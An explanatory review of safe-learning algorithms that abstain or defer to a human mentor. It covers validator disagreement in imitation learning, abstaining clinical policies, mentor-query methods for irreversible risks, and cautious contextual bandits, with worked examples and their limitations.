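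Stochastic policies require much more data. To halve both bounds for deterministic policies, the company needs four times as many flights of each kind. For stochastic policies, it needs about 32 times as many logged flights and 16 times as many tracked ones. Goel and colleagues prove that in general at least eight times as many logged examples are necessary, even for a one-step task, but leave open whether a better method could reach that minimum.

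If the expert is misspecified, meaning that no policy on the list copies the expert exactly, the algorithm lets validators depart from the logs but penalises them. Suppose the best policy on the list departs from the pilot at some point in 1 percent of flights, both at the training site and in the city. Even with unlimited data, ten validators and a matching penalty, the theorem guarantees only that the drone stops in at most 21 percent of training flights and incurs an extra cost of at most 0.21 *C* in the city. A similar result holds when a different pilot flies in the city, provided some policy on the list is close to both pilots.

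Goel and colleagues tested the method on LunarLander, a simulation of a spacecraft landing. They trained the base policy on 30 landings without wind, then added wind and a stronger initial push. They used 30 unlabelled landings under the new conditions to choose three validators. In 20 trials with a threshold of 2, the policy rarely stopped in the original conditions but often stopped in the wind, where handing over to the expert improved performance.

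The theorem doesn't explain this success. It limits the squared Hellinger distance between the policy's path and the expert's to a little over three times the threshold. That limit is more than 6 here, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. The researchers also chose the validators with a shortcut that the proofs don't cover. The fallback was the same expert that had produced the demonstrations, and the researchers had tuned it to land in the wind, so the experiment didn't test handing over to a weaker default.

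### The state at hand-over

Suppose the drone's battery lasts 20 minutes, and the drone normally flies 12 minutes to a depot where staff replace the battery. If the validators disagree, the drone turns round and flies home. In calm air, the return takes as long as the outward flight, so this default works up to minute 10. In the city, a tailwind on the way out becomes a headwind on the way back, and each minute of outward flight takes a minute and a half to fly back.

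| Drone stops at | Battery left | Time needed to fly home | Time needed to reach the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 6 | 14 minutes | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Minute 9 | 11 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 3 minutes |

The default can handle the situation at minute 6 but loses the drone at minute 9. It would have worked at that point in calm air, but the wind that made the validators disagree has also made the default less effective. A pilot who took over at minute 9 could fly on to the depot.

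Stopped regret, which measures soundness, is zero in both cases if the base policy did exactly what the pilot would have done. If the drone stops in 40 percent of its city flights, and a quarter of those stops come after minute 8, the company loses a tenth of those flights while meeting both requirements.

Goel and colleagues guarantee performance over the whole task only when the expert takes over. Until then, the policy has stayed close to the expert's path, so the expert can continue from the handover state about as well as usual. This argument does not apply to a default that the expert would not have used at that point. Even with the expert as fallback, the policy is only nearly as good as the expert, who may also fly badly in strong wind.

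The designer therefore has to check separately that the default works from every state in which the drone might stop. Goel and colleagues mention Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates the states from which a system can stay safe. This method needs an accurate model of how the drone will respond, which the company doesn't have for the windy city. The company could more simply serve only depots within six minutes' flight. The drone could then return from any point on its route unless the wind made the journey home take more than 2.3 times as long as the journey out.

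The designer also needs to know how often the drone will need the fallback. If the pilot's flights in the city pass through nearly the same states as those at the training site, few flights will stop. If the conditions are very different, the drone may stop on every flight, and the company would need enough pilots to take over all of them.

### Abstaining on a single decision

The state at hand-over is less of a problem when each case involves only one decision. If a clinic's learned policy abstains, the protocol takes over with the patient in the same condition as on arrival. In this simpler setting, Sawarni and colleagues use disagreement between policies to decide when a policy learned from past records should abstain.

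If the clinic knows the probability with which each past patient was likely to receive treatment, it can estimate how well any policy would have done. It counts only the patients who received what the policy recommends and divides each outcome by the probability of that choice. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Using half the records, find the policy with the highest estimated reward.
2. Keep every other policy whose estimated reward is close enough that it might really be the best.
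3. For each policy kept, make a version that follows it where it agrees with the leader and abstains where it doesn't.
4. Using the other half of the records, choose the version with the highest estimated reward, including a bonus *p* for each abstention.

The bonus makes abstaining worthwhile when the records don't show which of two recommendations is better. Suppose two policies differ on 20 percent of patients, with one recommending treatment and the other not. For each of these patients, the average of the two possible outcomes is also the average of what the two policies would earn. A version that abstains on all of them therefore scores 0.2*p* more than the average of the two policies, which is 0.01 more when *p* = 0.05. If both policies are within 0.01 of the best one, the abstaining version scores at least as well as the best.

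The statistical uncertainty about which of two policies is better grows roughly with the square root of the share of patients on whom they disagree, but the total bonus grows with the share itself. The bonus therefore outweighs the uncertainty when the policies disagree often, and when they rarely disagree, choosing the worse one makes little difference. Sawarni and colleagues use this to prove that regret relative to the best policy that never abstains falls in proportion to 1/(*pn*) for *n* records, apart from a logarithmic factor. Without the bonus, it falls only in proportion to 1/√*n*.

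The faster rate may help only when there are many records. For a simple class of policies and records from a trial that assigned treatment by coin toss, the new bound becomes smaller than the ordinary one only after about 50,000 records when *p* = 0.05, and after about 2,300 when *p* = 0.2. These figures ignore constants and assume that the class has a VC dimension, a measure of its variety, of 3. If the cases on which the policy abstains get no better care than a coin toss would give them, the bonus does not reflect a real benefit and the regret is again of order 1/√*n*.

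A coin toss can be useful, however, if the effects of the treatments may have changed since the clinic collected its records. Suppose the average outcomes could have worsened by a total of 0.1 across the two options. A clinic that commits to one option could lose the full 0.1, while one that tosses a coin would lose at most 0.05. Sawarni and colleagues show that planning for the worst change of this kind is equivalent to using a bonus of half the total, here 0.05.

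When the treatment probabilities are unknown, the algorithm estimates them along with the expected outcomes. The extra regret depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates, so a small error in one reduces the effect of an error in the other. With 10,000 records, errors of about 0.1 in each are small enough to preserve the faster rate. But every patient must have had a reasonable chance of receiving either option, and the records must contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors withheld treatment from patients who looked frail and did not record the frailty, the estimates could be badly wrong.

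### Using the baseline to fill the gaps

A clinic with an established protocol can follow it whenever the learned policy abstains. Sawarni and colleagues use this fallback in a method for safe policy improvement. Unlike conservative bandits, which use budgets, their method tests a new policy on past records before the clinic uses it to treat anyone.

The clinic sets aside some records for testing and runs the algorithm on the rest with several bonuses, from smallest to largest. A larger bonus makes the policy abstain more often. For each bonus, the clinic uses the protocol wherever the policy abstains and calculates a lower confidence limit on the improvement over the protocol alone. It adopts the first policy whose limit is above zero, and keeps the protocol if there is none. Each extra test adds another chance of a lucky result, so to keep the overall error rate at 5 percent across five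 tests, the clinic uses a rate of 1 percent for each.

Abstaining makes an improvement easier to detect, because patients whom both policies treat the same way add no noise to the comparison. Suppose a learned policy differs from the protocol on 60 percent of patients, improves the average outcome by 0.3 for a sixth of these, and makes no difference on average for the rest. Its average improvement across all patients is then 0.03. If each patient on whom the policies differ contributes noise with a standard deviation of 1, the policy would pass a single test on 1,600 patients at the 5 percent level about 46 percent of the time. A version that departs from the protocol only for the patients it helps has the same average improvement but would pass about 91 percent of the time, even at the stricter 1 percent level.

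Sawarni and colleagues compared this method with two versions of an earlier approach, high-confidence policy improvement, and with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the highest estimated reward. They used simulated data with up to 5,000 records, varying the noise and how far the baseline was from the best policy. Their method adopted a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5 percent of runs. With 500 records or fewer, the simpler method did better. With 1,000 or more, their method found improvements most often and gained the most on average across the baselines.

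These results support abstaining when there are enough records, but the test conditions were favourable. The benefit of treatment depended on the sum of two measurements, the treatment probabilities were known, and the population did not change between training and testing. In a separate experiment, abstaining usually beat choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward, but the scores included a bonus of 0.05 for each abstention, which accounts for some of the advantage.

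## Asking a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

Suppose a learner must choose between two untried actions. One leads to a state that earns 1 per round and the other to a state that earns 0, and the learner can never leave either state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner cannot tell which action is which. If it picks the first action with probability *p*, then over a million rounds it loses about *p* million when that action leads to Hell and (1 − *p*) million when it leads to Heaven. One of these figures is at least 500,000, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret in both cases.

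A default worth 0.5 per round doesn't solve the problem. With one untried action, a learner that always plays the default gives up 500,000 if the action leads to Heaven, and a learner that tries the action gives up 500,000 if it leads to Hell. Conservative exploration with a 10 percent allowance could try the action only in the last tenth of the run, when the result is of little use.

Most learning theory assumes the learner can make up for early losses later. In an ordinary bandit problem, trying a bad action 1,000 times loses at most 1,000 units of reward, or 0.001 per round over a million rounds, whereas in the Heaven or Hell problem, trying a bad action once can lose a million. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state like Hell a trap and points out that algorithms designed for low regret in general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

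Researchers usually exclude traps by resetting the learner at intervals or, as with CUCRL2, by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious method is to measure regret from whatever state the learner has reached, so that a learner in Hell has no further regret because every action there is equally bad. These methods are reasonable for a simulator but not for surgery or a spacecraft, two of Kosoy's examples.

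Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor. Suppose a program is learning to run a reactor at a chemical plant. Every minute, it reads the temperature on a scale from 0 to 1 and either heats or cools the reactor. Heating at the wrong moment can start a runaway reaction that destroys the reactor. The mentor is an experienced operator, and the planned run lasts a million minutes, or almost two years.

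### Asking only in unfamiliar states

In each round, the program sees the current state and decides whether to ask the mentor. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and then chooses its own action. It receives no other feedback, because nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one has happened.

The program contains a learned algorithm that predicts the mentor's action. It also stores the unfamiliar states in which it has asked for help, along with the mentor's answers. Each round has four steps:

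1. The learned algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
2. Among the stored states where the mentor chose that same action, the program finds the one closest to the current state.
3. If the distance is more than a threshold *ε*, or there is no such state, the program asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, the program takes the proposed action.

The paper calls the learned algorithm the "default", but the fail-safe here is the mentor.

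Suppose *ε* is 0.02, the operator has heated at a temperature of 0.700 and cooled at 0.740, and the reading is now 0.715. If the learned algorithm proposes heating, the nearest matching answer is 0.015 away, so the program heats. If it proposes cooling, the nearest matching answer is 0.025 away, so the program asks the operator.

The program also asks the mentor in a small, randomly chosen share of all rounds. The learned algorithm trains only on these answers, because answers from unfamiliar states would be a biased sample. In a familiar state, the published algorithm takes the proposed action even if the mentor has just given a different answer to a random question. A designer could have the program take the mentor's action in those rounds without weakening the guarantee.

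The threshold protects the reactor only if the mentor's advice carries over to similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. Let *μ*(*s*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in this round after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *π*(*s*) be the mentor's action. For any two states *s* and *s*′, the assumption is that

|*μ*(*s*, *π*(*s*)) − *μ*(*s*, *π*(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *s* and *s*′).

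With *L* = 1, using advice from a state 0.015 away adds at most 0.015 to the risk. The program needs a way to measure distances between states, but not the value of *L*.

This assumption excludes sudden jumps in risk. If the operator heats just below 0.72 and cools just above it, both actions must be almost equally safe at 0.72. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would be small for two very different cases.

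### Why a low average risk is not enough

An algorithm whose regret is √*T* has an average regret of 0.001 over a million rounds. If regret measures the extra probability of catastrophe, such a low average is useless, because a reactor with a 0.001 chance of exploding each minute has almost no chance of lasting a million minutes.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of *μ* over all rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the average difference between the logarithm of the mentor's product and the logarithm of the program's, with both products calculated on the states the program actually visits. A regret of 0.03 means the program's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 97 percent of the mentor's, and a regret of 0.3 means it is about 74 percent.

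The aim is for this total to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. This is possible even though risks accumulate within a run, because the designer chooses a smaller *ε* for a longer run. Because of the logarithm, every action must also have some minimum chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues drop this condition in a second version of the guarantee, which adds the differences in *μ* instead of multiplying the values.

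### Three reductions

Each of the proof's three parts turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. Suppose the operator heats below some threshold and cools above it, and the threshold is one of 1,000 known values.

The first reduction limits how often the learned algorithm disagrees with the mentor. If the algorithm received every answer, it could follow a majority vote of the thresholds that fit the answers so far. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of these thresholds, so it would make at most nine mistakes. If it receives answers in a random sample of 31,600 of the million rounds, it still makes at most nine mistakes in those rounds on average, and therefore at most about 285 in the whole run. In general, if an algorithm has a regret of at most *R*(*k*) over *k* rounds with full feedback, asking in *k* of *T* rounds gives a regret of at most (*T*/*k*) ·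 *R*(*k*).

The number of mistakes stays this low only because the operator's rule is on the list. An algorithm with the usual √*k* bound could make about 178 mistakes in the sampled rounds and 5,600 overall, which is too many for the next step.

The second reduction limits the harm from each mistake. The program acts on a mistaken proposal only if the mentor chose the same action in a state at most *ε* away, so local generalisation limits the extra risk to *Lε*. With *L* = 1 and *ε* = 0.001, 285 mistakes add at most about 0.285 to the total risk. The program also has to ask the mentor in unfamiliar states. The states it stores when its proposals there are correct must be more than 0.001 apart for each action, so only about 1,000 can fit. Including the rounds with mistaken proposals, this adds at most about 1,300 questions.

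The third reduction goes from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward without changing the program. It assumes that next-state probabilities also satisfy local generalisation. The program never uses *μ*, so the bound on risk holds simultaneously for every definition of *μ* that fits the assumption. Plaut and colleagues use this to show that, at any time, the program is about as likely as the mentor to be in any given set of states, such as those in which the reactor is ruined.

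Regret is the sum of two parts. State-based regret comes from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached, and action-based regret comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the states the program does reach. With rewards between 0 and 1, total regret is at most *T* + 1 times the bound on risk, or about 285,000 in the example. The program's average reward per round is therefore at most 0.285 below the mentor's. If *L* is 0.1 instead of 1, this gap is at most 0.0285.

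If the total risk shrinks towards zero, the regret therefore grows more slowly than *T*. The number of questions also grows more slowly than *T*. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for problems with irreversible errors and infinitely many states. They measure regret against a mentor who runs the reactor separately from the same starting state, so a program that reaches Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven has a regret of almost *T*.

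### How many questions it takes

For a state described by *n* numbers, the number of questions and the regret in reward are both of order *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), and the bound on total risk is of order *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). The table uses a million rounds and ignores constants and other factors.

| Numbers describing the state | *ε* | Questions in unfamiliar states | Random questions for training | Risk factor |
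|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 100,000 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 285,000 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

The last column leaves out factors including *L*, the complexity of the class of possible rules, and the logarithm of *T*, which is about 14. In the threshold example, these factors multiplied 0.03 by nine.

The program has to ask much more often as the number of measurements grows, because each measurement adds a dimension and covering a space with more dimensions takes many more points. Ten evenly spaced points cover a line to within about 0.1, but a grid with the same spacing in five dimensions has 100,000 points. With one measurement, the program would ask in about 3 percent of rounds. With 100 measurements, it would ask in about 93 percent, so it would rarely act on its own. Lowering the share to 1 percent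 would take 100 million rounds with one measurement and 10²⁴ with five.

The theorem allows slightly better settings than these. In one dimension, 10,000 random questions and an *ε* of 0.0001 would give a risk factor of 0.01, with about 10,000 questions in unfamiliar states. In five dimensions, the best settings lower the factor only from 0.32 to about 0.28.

A state space with many dimensions may still be manageable if the program encounters only a small part of it. A reactor might have 50 sensors whose readings all rise and fall together. The stored states would then lie close to a line, so the program would need far fewer of them than the formula gives for 50 dimensions. Plaut and colleagues also propose starting from existing records of the mentor's decisions, so the program doesn't have to cover the space with new questions. SeqRejectron avoids the problem by checking whether policies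 disagree instead of measuring how far apart states are, but it needs data from the new conditions before deployment.

The mentor's rule must also be fairly simple, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their counterexample divides a scale from 0 to 1 into many sections, and one of two actions is correct in each. Both actions are safe at the edges of a section, and the wrong one is riskiest in the middle, so local generalisation holds. But the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others.

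With 10,000 sections, *L* = 1 and 1,000 questions, the program must guess in at least 9,000 sections. It is wrong in about 450,000 of a million rounds. Each wrong action adds about 0.000025 to the risk on average, but together they leave the program only about a one in 80,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

An operator is unlikely to follow a rule with thousands of reversals, but the designer still has to specify a limited class of rules that includes the operator's. If the threshold could be anywhere on a continuous scale, the proof also requires some randomness in the temperature. Otherwise, an adversary could keep choosing temperatures between the highest known to need heating and the lowest known to need cooling.

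### Two earlier approaches

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor (the paper's "advisor"). From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it takes the action. Otherwise, it lets the mentor decide and uses the result to update the probabilities.

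Suppose ten hypotheses remain and the agent plans to heat. If the operator sometimes heats at this temperature under nine of the hypotheses but never does under the tenth, the agent asks. If the tenth becomes improbable enough, the agent discards it and can heat without asking.

The check works because Kosoy assumes the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap. The advisor must also take the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability in every state. An advisor who always acts safely but picks the best action only one time in ten would qualify. The agent can therefore become much better than its advisor, and Kosoy measures the agent's regret against the best possible policy.

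For an effective horizon of a million rounds, Kosoy's regret bound is of order 31,600 and the number of delegations is of order 32, again ignoring other factors. But with ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who picks the best action 10 percent of the time, those factors multiply the regret bound by more than 70, which makes it useless at this horizon. The numbers of states and actions must also be finite.

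*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose list of models may be infinite but must include the true one. In each round, the agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold *β*, such as 99 percent. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws a world model and a mentor model at random according to its beliefs. It asks for help when the mentor's expected reward under the drawn models exceeds this worst case by more than a random margin, or when the worst case is zero.

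The main safety result covers any event that has never happened, even if the designer hasn't thought of it. Suppose the event is mixing two chemicals in the reactor for the first time. One model on the list matches the real world exactly, except that mixing them reduces all later rewards to zero. No observation can contradict this model until somebody mixes them. If *β* is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so the worst case for mixing is zero later reward. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor.

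If *w* is the agent's initial probability for this model, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − *β*)/*w*. If *w* is one in a million, a bound of 1 percent requires 1 − *β* to be 10⁻⁸. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise the agent's probability for the true model and for those that have matched it so far.

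They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same point, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. This comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so it doesn't penalise earlier disasters, but the safety result protects against those.

The agent can improve on the mentor's choices. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however high *β* is.

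| | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible states | finitely many | no finite limit | infinitely many, with a distance between them |
| Assumption about the mentor | always safe, sometimes optimal | policy is on the agent's list | follows one rule from a known class |
| Reward compared with | the best policy | the mentor, from the agent's current position | the mentor, from the starting state |
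| Limits for a run of known length | yes | no | yes |
| Main difficulty | needs a short list of hypotheses | generally impossible to compute | needs many questions in high dimensions |

Cohen and Hutter assume the least about the mentor, but their safety result doesn't cover the mentor's own actions, so it rules out a disaster only if the mentor can also be trusted not to cause one. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm requires much less computation than theirs in principle, but they say it isn't ready for practical use either, partly because building the list of candidate rules is slow.

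### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

A guarantee that a program will do nearly as well as its mentor does not make the program safe if the mentor is unsafe. If the operator's rule has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the reactor each minute, the reactor has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million minutes. With a program whose regret is 0.03, the chance would be about 36 percent. For a 99 percent chance, the rule's risk per minute would have to be about one in 100 million. Plaut and colleagues (2024) argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

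Occasional slips cause a different problem, because the proof assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. Suppose a tired operator says "heat" at a temperature where the usual answer is "cool". The program stores this answer and from then on treats heating as familiar at nearby temperatures. A majority vote that eliminates every threshold contradicted by an answer would permanently eliminate the correct one. A weighted vote like Hedge would only lower the correct threshold's weight, so later answers could correct the error.

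A mentor's mistake can also have lasting effects in the two earlier methods. If Kosoy's advisor takes a dangerous action once and the reactor survives, the agent rules out every hypothesis under which the advisor never takes that action. It may then treat the action as safe. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, the mistake creates a precedent, so the safety result no longer covers that event.

In all of these methods, the program asks the mentor to choose the action. The mentor could instead watch the program and step in when something looks wrong. Cohen and Hutter warn that such a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. For example, an operator could approve 40 small adjustments that each look harmless but together overheat the reactor.

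All three models assume that the answer arrives before the program has to act. If the temperature rises by 0.01 per minute and the operator takes five minutes to reply, the state will have moved by 0.05 when the answer arrives. That is 50 times the threshold of 0.001, so the possible extra risk from following the answer is also 50 times as high. The program needs a safe action to take while it waits, and the models don't provide one.

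The number of questions alone can make the mentor unavailable. In one dimension, the operator would get a question every half hour on average, day and night, for almost two years. At 30 seconds per answer, that is about 260 hours of work. In five dimensions, the operator would get a question about every three minutes, for a total of about 2,600 hours. More of the questions would come early in the run or after conditions change, because that is when most of the unfamiliar states appear.

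No single person could be on call all that time, so the plant would use several operators on different shifts. They might have different thresholds, and then no single rule would match all their answers. The plant could have them agree on a written procedure first, but this would only help in the cases it covers.

The program may also ask for help when the operator is busiest. A power cut could put the reactor in an unfamiliar state while setting off alarms elsewhere in the plant. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, but their algorithm doesn't specify what to do if a question goes unanswered. A plant could add an automatic shutdown, but only if shutting down is safe in every state where the program might ask.

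### When the distance measure misses what matters

The program asks only if it detects that a state is unfamiliar. Suppose a blocked pipe has halved the flow of coolant, but the program measures only temperature. At 0.715, it finds that the operator previously heated at 0.7148, so it heats without asking. An operator who knew about the pipe would have cooled. The calculation of extra risk fails here because the two states are close in temperature but differ in the risk from heating.

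Adding a flow sensor fixes this problem but makes the program ask more questions. The number of random questions in the table rises from 31,600 with one measurement to 100,000 with two and 316,000 with five. The designer would therefore like to leave out any measurement that doesn't affect the decision, but a measurement can look irrelevant just because nothing has yet gone wrong with the thing it measures.

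The scale of each measurement also affects when the program asks. If the flow normally varies between 0.49 and 0.51 on its scale, a fall to 0.48 might be a serious warning, but it adds very little to the distance. Stretching the scale would make the program ask sooner, but it would also make it ask more often about harmless variations in flow.

Plaut and colleagues liken knowing exact distances to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. Their guarantee doesn't allow for errors in the distances. An error that makes a familiar state look new only wastes the operator's time, but one that makes a new state look familiar removes the fail-safe without anyone noticing.

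## Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that companies should not deploy learned systems in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but notes that commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway. Liaw and Plaut study what a system with no mentor can learn when its only protection is the option to do nothing.

Suppose a building firm takes on jobs at a fixed price. A learned policy sets the price and plans the work, and it does well on ordinary house extensions. For each enquiry, the firm either declines, which earns 0, or takes the job on the policy's terms, which Liaw and Plaut call committing. The price limits the profit, but the loss has no limit if the work overruns. The firm chooses its units so that the highest expected profit from a job is 1. It never learns what a declined job would have earned.

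One or more measurements describe each job. A job at 0 is typical of those the policy learned from, and a job's distance from 0 measures how unfamiliar it is. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing has a positive expected reward at 0, that the expected reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and that the jobs are independent draws from one distribution. With *L* = 1, the expected loss is at most 5 at distance 5 and at most 500 at distance 500. The distance therefore limits the harm from each job, but no single limit covers every job. These assumptions replace the bounded harm and known slack that conservative bandits need. They also avoid the Heaven or Hell problem, because the firm knows that committing is worthwhile at 0 and can work outwards from there.

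### Why a safe option is not enough

The first theorem covers input distributions with infinite expected distance from 0. For any such distribution, there is a reward function under which every algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

To prove this, let the expected reward of committing be 1 − *L* × distance. Declining earns 0, so taking a first job at distance *d* adds at least *Ld* − 1 to the regret. On average this is *L* times the expected distance, minus 1, which is infinite because the expected distance is infinite. Later rounds cannot reduce this regret, because each round is compared with the better action for that job, so its regret is never negative.

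For example, suppose half of all jobs are at distance 1, a quarter at distance 2, an eighth at distance 4 and so on. Each of these infinitely many groups adds one half to the expected distance, so the expected distance is infinite. With *L* = 1, a firm that takes its first job without looking at it has an even chance of losing nothing, but it has about one chance in 1,000 of losing more than 1,000, and about one in a million of losing more than a million. The proof also works if the algorithm commits only with some fixed probability, or abstains for a fixed number of rounds before it commits.

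Declining is a perfect fail-safe for the firm in this example, because a firm that declined every job would have no regret. The option to decline doesn't protect a firm that uses a standard bandit algorithm, because such an algorithm tries every action once before comparing them, however unusual the first job is.

*Contextual Bandits for Unbounded Context Distributions* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) allows inputs at any distance, but the first algorithm it describes treats an action as infinitely promising until it has tried that action a set number of times. This is reasonable there because the paper assumes a fixed limit on how much worse one action can be than another. For the building firm, that would mean a limit on overruns.

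### When every job is unfamiliar

A cautious algorithm can fail too. Suppose the firm plans for *T* jobs, and every one of them is at distance *T*. Committing might earn 1 on every job, or its expected reward might be 1 − *L* × distance, which means an expected loss of *LT* − 1 on each. The second theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret here:

1. Until the firm takes a job, it sees nothing that depends on which case is true. The probability *q* that it ever takes one is therefore the same in both cases.
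2. In the bad case, the expected regret is at least *q*(*LT* − 1), because the first job alone has an expected loss of *LT* − 1.
3. In the good case, the expected regret is at least (1 − *q*)*T*, because a firm that never takes a job misses a reward of 1 every time.
4. These two figures add up to a weighted average of *LT* − 1 and *T*, which is at least the smaller of the two. The regret in one of the cases is therefore at least half of that smaller number.

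With *L* = 1 and 1,000 jobs, the regret in one of the cases is at least 499.5, or about half a unit per job. Longer runs don't reduce this average, since the distance grows with *T*.

If every job were at distance 10 instead, the firm could find out by taking a few test jobs. Each would have an expected loss of 9 in the bad case, which is small over a run of 1,000 jobs. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only relative to the length of the run. A loss of 1,000 cancels the most that 1,000 jobs could earn, but over a million jobs it comes to only 0.001 per job. By contrast, the damage from a trap like the one in the Heaven or Hell problem grows with the length of the run.

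### The trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm tests the policy only where a mistake is affordable. It draws a trusted region around 0 with a radius of ln *T* and divides it into bins, which are small cubes with sides of *w* = *T*^(−1/(*n* + 2)) for *n* measurements. For a million jobs and one measurement, the radius is 13.8, *w* is 0.01 and there are about 2,760 bins. For each job, the firm has three possible responses:

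- If the job falls outside all the bins, decline it.
- If earlier results have certified its bin as harmful, decline it.
- Otherwise, take the job and add the result to the bin's average.

The results certify a bin as harmful when

average reward + *γ* + *L*√*n* · *w* < 0.

The margin *γ* allows for random variation and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of jobs so far in the bin. The last term is the most that the expected reward can vary within a bin.

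A bin with no results has an infinite margin, so the firm always takes the first job that falls in it. The algorithm therefore also tries everything once, but only inside the region, where the expected loss from a job is at most about *L* ln *T*, or 13.8 in the example. Within the region, it has to lean towards committing when the evidence is unclear, because declining a job provides no new evidence.

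### Two kinds of regret

For a fixed distribution of inputs, Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most of order

(*L* + *σ*²) · *T*^((*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)) · (ln *T*)^(*n* + 1) + *T* · *P*(distance ≥ ln *T*),

where *σ* measures the noise in individual results.

The second term bounds what the firm loses by abstaining too much. The firm declines every job outside the region, and each could have earned at most 1. For a fixed distribution, the share of jobs outside the region shrinks as the radius grows, so this term is sublinear. If every job is at distance *T*, the share is always 1 and the bound is linear, as the second theorem requires.

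The first term is the loss from committing wrongly. If the average loss in a bin is *m*, certifying it takes a number of jobs proportional to 1/*m*², so the bin's total loss is proportional to 1/*m*. A bin with almost no loss per job may never be certified, but each job in it adds a loss at most proportional to *w*. Narrower bins reduce this second loss but increase the number of bins to test, and the algorithm sets *w* to balance the two.

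The firm can do worse than always abstaining only by wrongly committing to a job, since a job it declines earns 0 under both policies. Its protection against doing worse than this fail-safe therefore doesn't depend on how often unfamiliar jobs arrive.

### A million jobs

Suppose the true expected reward is 1 minus a job's distance from typical, so only jobs within 1 of typical are worth taking. The next table shows how long certification takes if the results match their expected values, using *L* = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the standard constant for the margin.

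| Distance | Expected reward | Jobs before certification | Total loss in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 13,818 | 1,382 |
| 2 | −1 | 115 | 115 |
| 5 | −4 | 8 | 32 |
| 13 | −12 | 1 | 12 |

The total regret depends on where the jobs fall. Suppose they follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that the expected distance from a typical job is infinite. Half the jobs are then within 1 of typical, but 4.6 percent are outside the trusted region. The next table gives approximate regret over a million jobs, for this reward and for a policy that earns 1 on every job.

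| Expected reward of committing | Regret from wrong commits | Regret from needless abstention | Regret of always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the distance | 105,000 | 0 | 279,000 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 46,000 | 1,000,000 |

In both cases the algorithm does much better than always abstaining, though the theorem alone does not show this. Even without its constants, the first term of the bound is 1.9 million for this run. It falls below 1 per job only after about 24 million jobs, or about 10²⁰ jobs with two measurements.

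The loss from abstaining also falls slowly when the tails are heavy. With a billion jobs, the radius is 20.7 and 3.1 percent of jobs are still outside it. A designer who knows the tails are heavy could instead use a radius of *T*^0.2, which is 63 and leaves out only 1 percent, but a single test could then lose about 63.

More measurements also make it harder for the algorithm to learn which jobs to decline. With five measurements and a million jobs, the region contains about 50 billion bins. Unless the jobs are tightly clustered, nearly every one is the first in its bin, so the firm takes almost every job inside the region. The radius still limits the loss from each job.

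### Simulations

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one measurement, the same two reward functions and up to 500,000 rounds, repeating each setting with ten random seeds. The inputs followed either the Cauchy distribution or a light-tailed Gaussian distribution with variance 5. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that also divides the inputs into bins but explores without regard to distance.

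When committing always earned 1, caution had no benefit. Lipschitz UCB1 and the new algorithm both did well, and always abstaining did worst. When the reward fell with distance, always committing did very badly, and the regret from always abstaining grew in proportion to *T*. Lipschitz UCB1 still did well on Gaussian inputs but failed badly on Cauchy inputs, while the new algorithm did well on both.

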